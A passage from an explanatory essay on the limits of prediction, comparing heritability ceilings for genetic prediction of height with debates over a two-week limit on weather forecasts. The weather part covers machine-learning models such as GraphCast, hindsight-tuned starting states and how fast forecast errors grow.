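The ceiling that heritability sets on genetic prediction is specific to one population and environment. Suppose that genes contribute 40 cm² to the variance of height and the environment contributes 10 cm², which gives a heritability of 80%. If a famine affects some families much more than others and raises the environmental part to 40 cm², the heritability falls to 50%, even though every genetic variant has the same effect as before. Better food for everyone, on the other hand, could make the whole population taller without changing the heritability.

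The limits also differ greatly between outcomes. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated a heritability of only 0.075 for a person's number of children, so genetic data would probably have improved predictions in the fertility contest very little.

### Why weather forecasts may have a time limit

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how that state will change. The features are the observations used for that estimate, and the outcome is the weather on a later day. If the current state fully determines the future, a forecaster who knew it exactly would have a Bayes error of zero. Meteorologists want to know how much error remains when the observations are nearly perfect.

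In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error that starts at an eighth of its maximum size reaches the maximum in 15 days. But with steady doubling, each halving of the initial error adds five days, so good enough observations could extend the forecast indefinitely.

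Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that how far ahead weather can be predicted has a fixed limit, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a single cloud soon affects the forecast of the surrounding storm, and later that of the whole weather system.

A simplified calculation shows how this leads to a limit. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from weather systems of half the largest size to the largest ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size divides the time by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. The earlier steps therefore take 3.1 days, 2.0 days, 1.3 days and so on. This infinite series sums to 5/(1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days, so even an error in the tiniest eddies reaches the largest weather systems in about two weeks. If observations were perfect down to a thousandth of the largest size, any further improvement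 could extend the forecast by only about three hours.

Vonich and Hakim point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, including friction, and that Lorenz later acknowledged its weaknesses. Newer estimates often come from twin experiments, in which researchers run a detailed physical model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the two runs take to differ as much as two unrelated weather states. In such experiments, errors levelled off after about 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Another study estimated that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts at middle latitudes to about 15 days. These experiments don't require accurate forecasts of real weather, but they assume that errors grow in the real atmosphere as they do in the model.

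### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a weather-forecasting neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020 and compared it with what actually happened. They then adjusted the starting state by gradient descent to reduce the error, without changing the network.

When Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of forecasts to fit the next 14 days of weather, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 starting times, they fitted the next 32 days. A forecast counts as useful if its departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. The adjusted forecasts stayed above this threshold for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days. They argued that the real atmosphere is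 probably at least this predictable on large scales, and that errors in small features may have only a weak effect on large ones.

The search for each starting state used the weather it was supposed to predict, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. A successful search does not prove that the outcome was predictable. For example, suppose a model's state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the model predicts heads if the number is at least ½ and tails otherwise, then doubles the number and drops any whole part. These steps read off the number's binary digits in order. For any record of 30 coin flips, some starting number reproduces all of them, but nobody could have known which number to choose before the flips.

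GraphCast has much less freedom than this model. Its starting state has only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. The adjustments were also physically plausible. On average, they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. The method also worked with a second reconstruction of past weather.

However, many of the adjustments seem to compensate for GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21% at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted information, which may explain part of the difference.

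They examined this problem in a follow-up with 36 new starting times. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, also tried leaving the starting state alone and adjusting the network's weights to fit each ten-day period:

| What they adjusted with hindsight | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
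| Network | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Network, separately for each day | 87% |

Good results with an adjusted starting state are therefore weak evidence that errors in the original starting state were the problem. In another experiment, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both networks. The resulting states reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim concede that the follow-up makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain, and that they do not know how much of the improvement is real and how much is overfitting.

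### Do the networks understate error growth?

Networks such as GraphCast do not show the rapid early growth of tiny errors that Lorenz's limit depends on. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported this for Pangu-Weather in 2023, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) finds a similar weakness in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. If small errors grow too slowly in GraphCast, a well-chosen starting state can influence its forecasts for longer than it could influence the real weather.

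Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026) attribute the slow error growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, for which they could calculate the true behaviour. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors. A network trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times had an error growth rate about eight times too low, yet its forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate than those of a network trained on complete data. This is another case where extra features made a trained predictor worse.

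Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps, showed a similar pattern. Errors grew slowly in the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. Errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop may instead occur because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add its own errors at each one.

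They also trained networks to work out past weather from present weather, and one was useful for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states, and small errors grow very quickly when a physical model runs in reverse. The networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the real one, so slow error growth in GraphCast is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

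The objection does not prove that the two-week limit is right. Physical models also simplify small processes, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn against assuming that a network is wrong whenever its results differ from a physical model's. The main disagreement is about how strongly small errors affect large weather systems. Vonich and Hakim suggest running the adjusted starting states in detailed physical models as future work, which would be a useful test.

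None of this changes the Bayes error of weather forecasting, which depends on the atmosphere and on the observations available when the forecast is made. The adjusted starting states contain information from the future, so a forecaster could not have used them as features. At most, the 30-day result is a reason to revise an estimate of how far the Bayes error would fall with nearly perfect observations, and the follow-up weakens that reason.

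### When to trust a ceiling from outside

The ceiling for common height variants is more trustworthy than the two-week limit because predictions have come close to it. Geneticists had expected the gap between scores and this ceiling to close as studies grew, and Wainschtein and colleagues note that it has closed for height. If a score using only these variants had explained well over 50% of the variation in height, it would have shown that the ceiling was wrong. The higher ceilings for whole genomes and for relatives have not yet been tested this way.

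Weather forecasts are still too far from the two-week limit to test it. A network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on ERA5 made useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead, by the usual threshold. The twin experiments agree fairly well with each other, but the physical models they use may share the same faults, just as teams in a prediction contest may all miss the same pattern.

An outside estimate can also depend on a particular method without this being obvious. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed a nearest-neighbour method, in which a forecaster searches the records for a day almost identical to today. It therefore reflected the estimation error of that method and does not apply to neural networks, which are a different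 model class.

Heritability studies and atmospheric twin experiments do not depend on a forecasting method in this way, but each relies on assumptions that could make its estimated limit too high or too low. Shared family environments can make the limit on accuracy estimated from relatives too high, and unmeasured variants make the one estimated from DNA data too low. A simulated atmosphere overestimates how far ahead weather can be predicted if its small errors grow too slowly, and underestimates it if they affect large weather systems too strongly. Forecasts issued before the weather occurred that remained useful well beyond two weeks would show that the present limit is too short. Failure to produce them would be much weaker evidence that the limit is right, since the forecasting models or the observations might be at fault.
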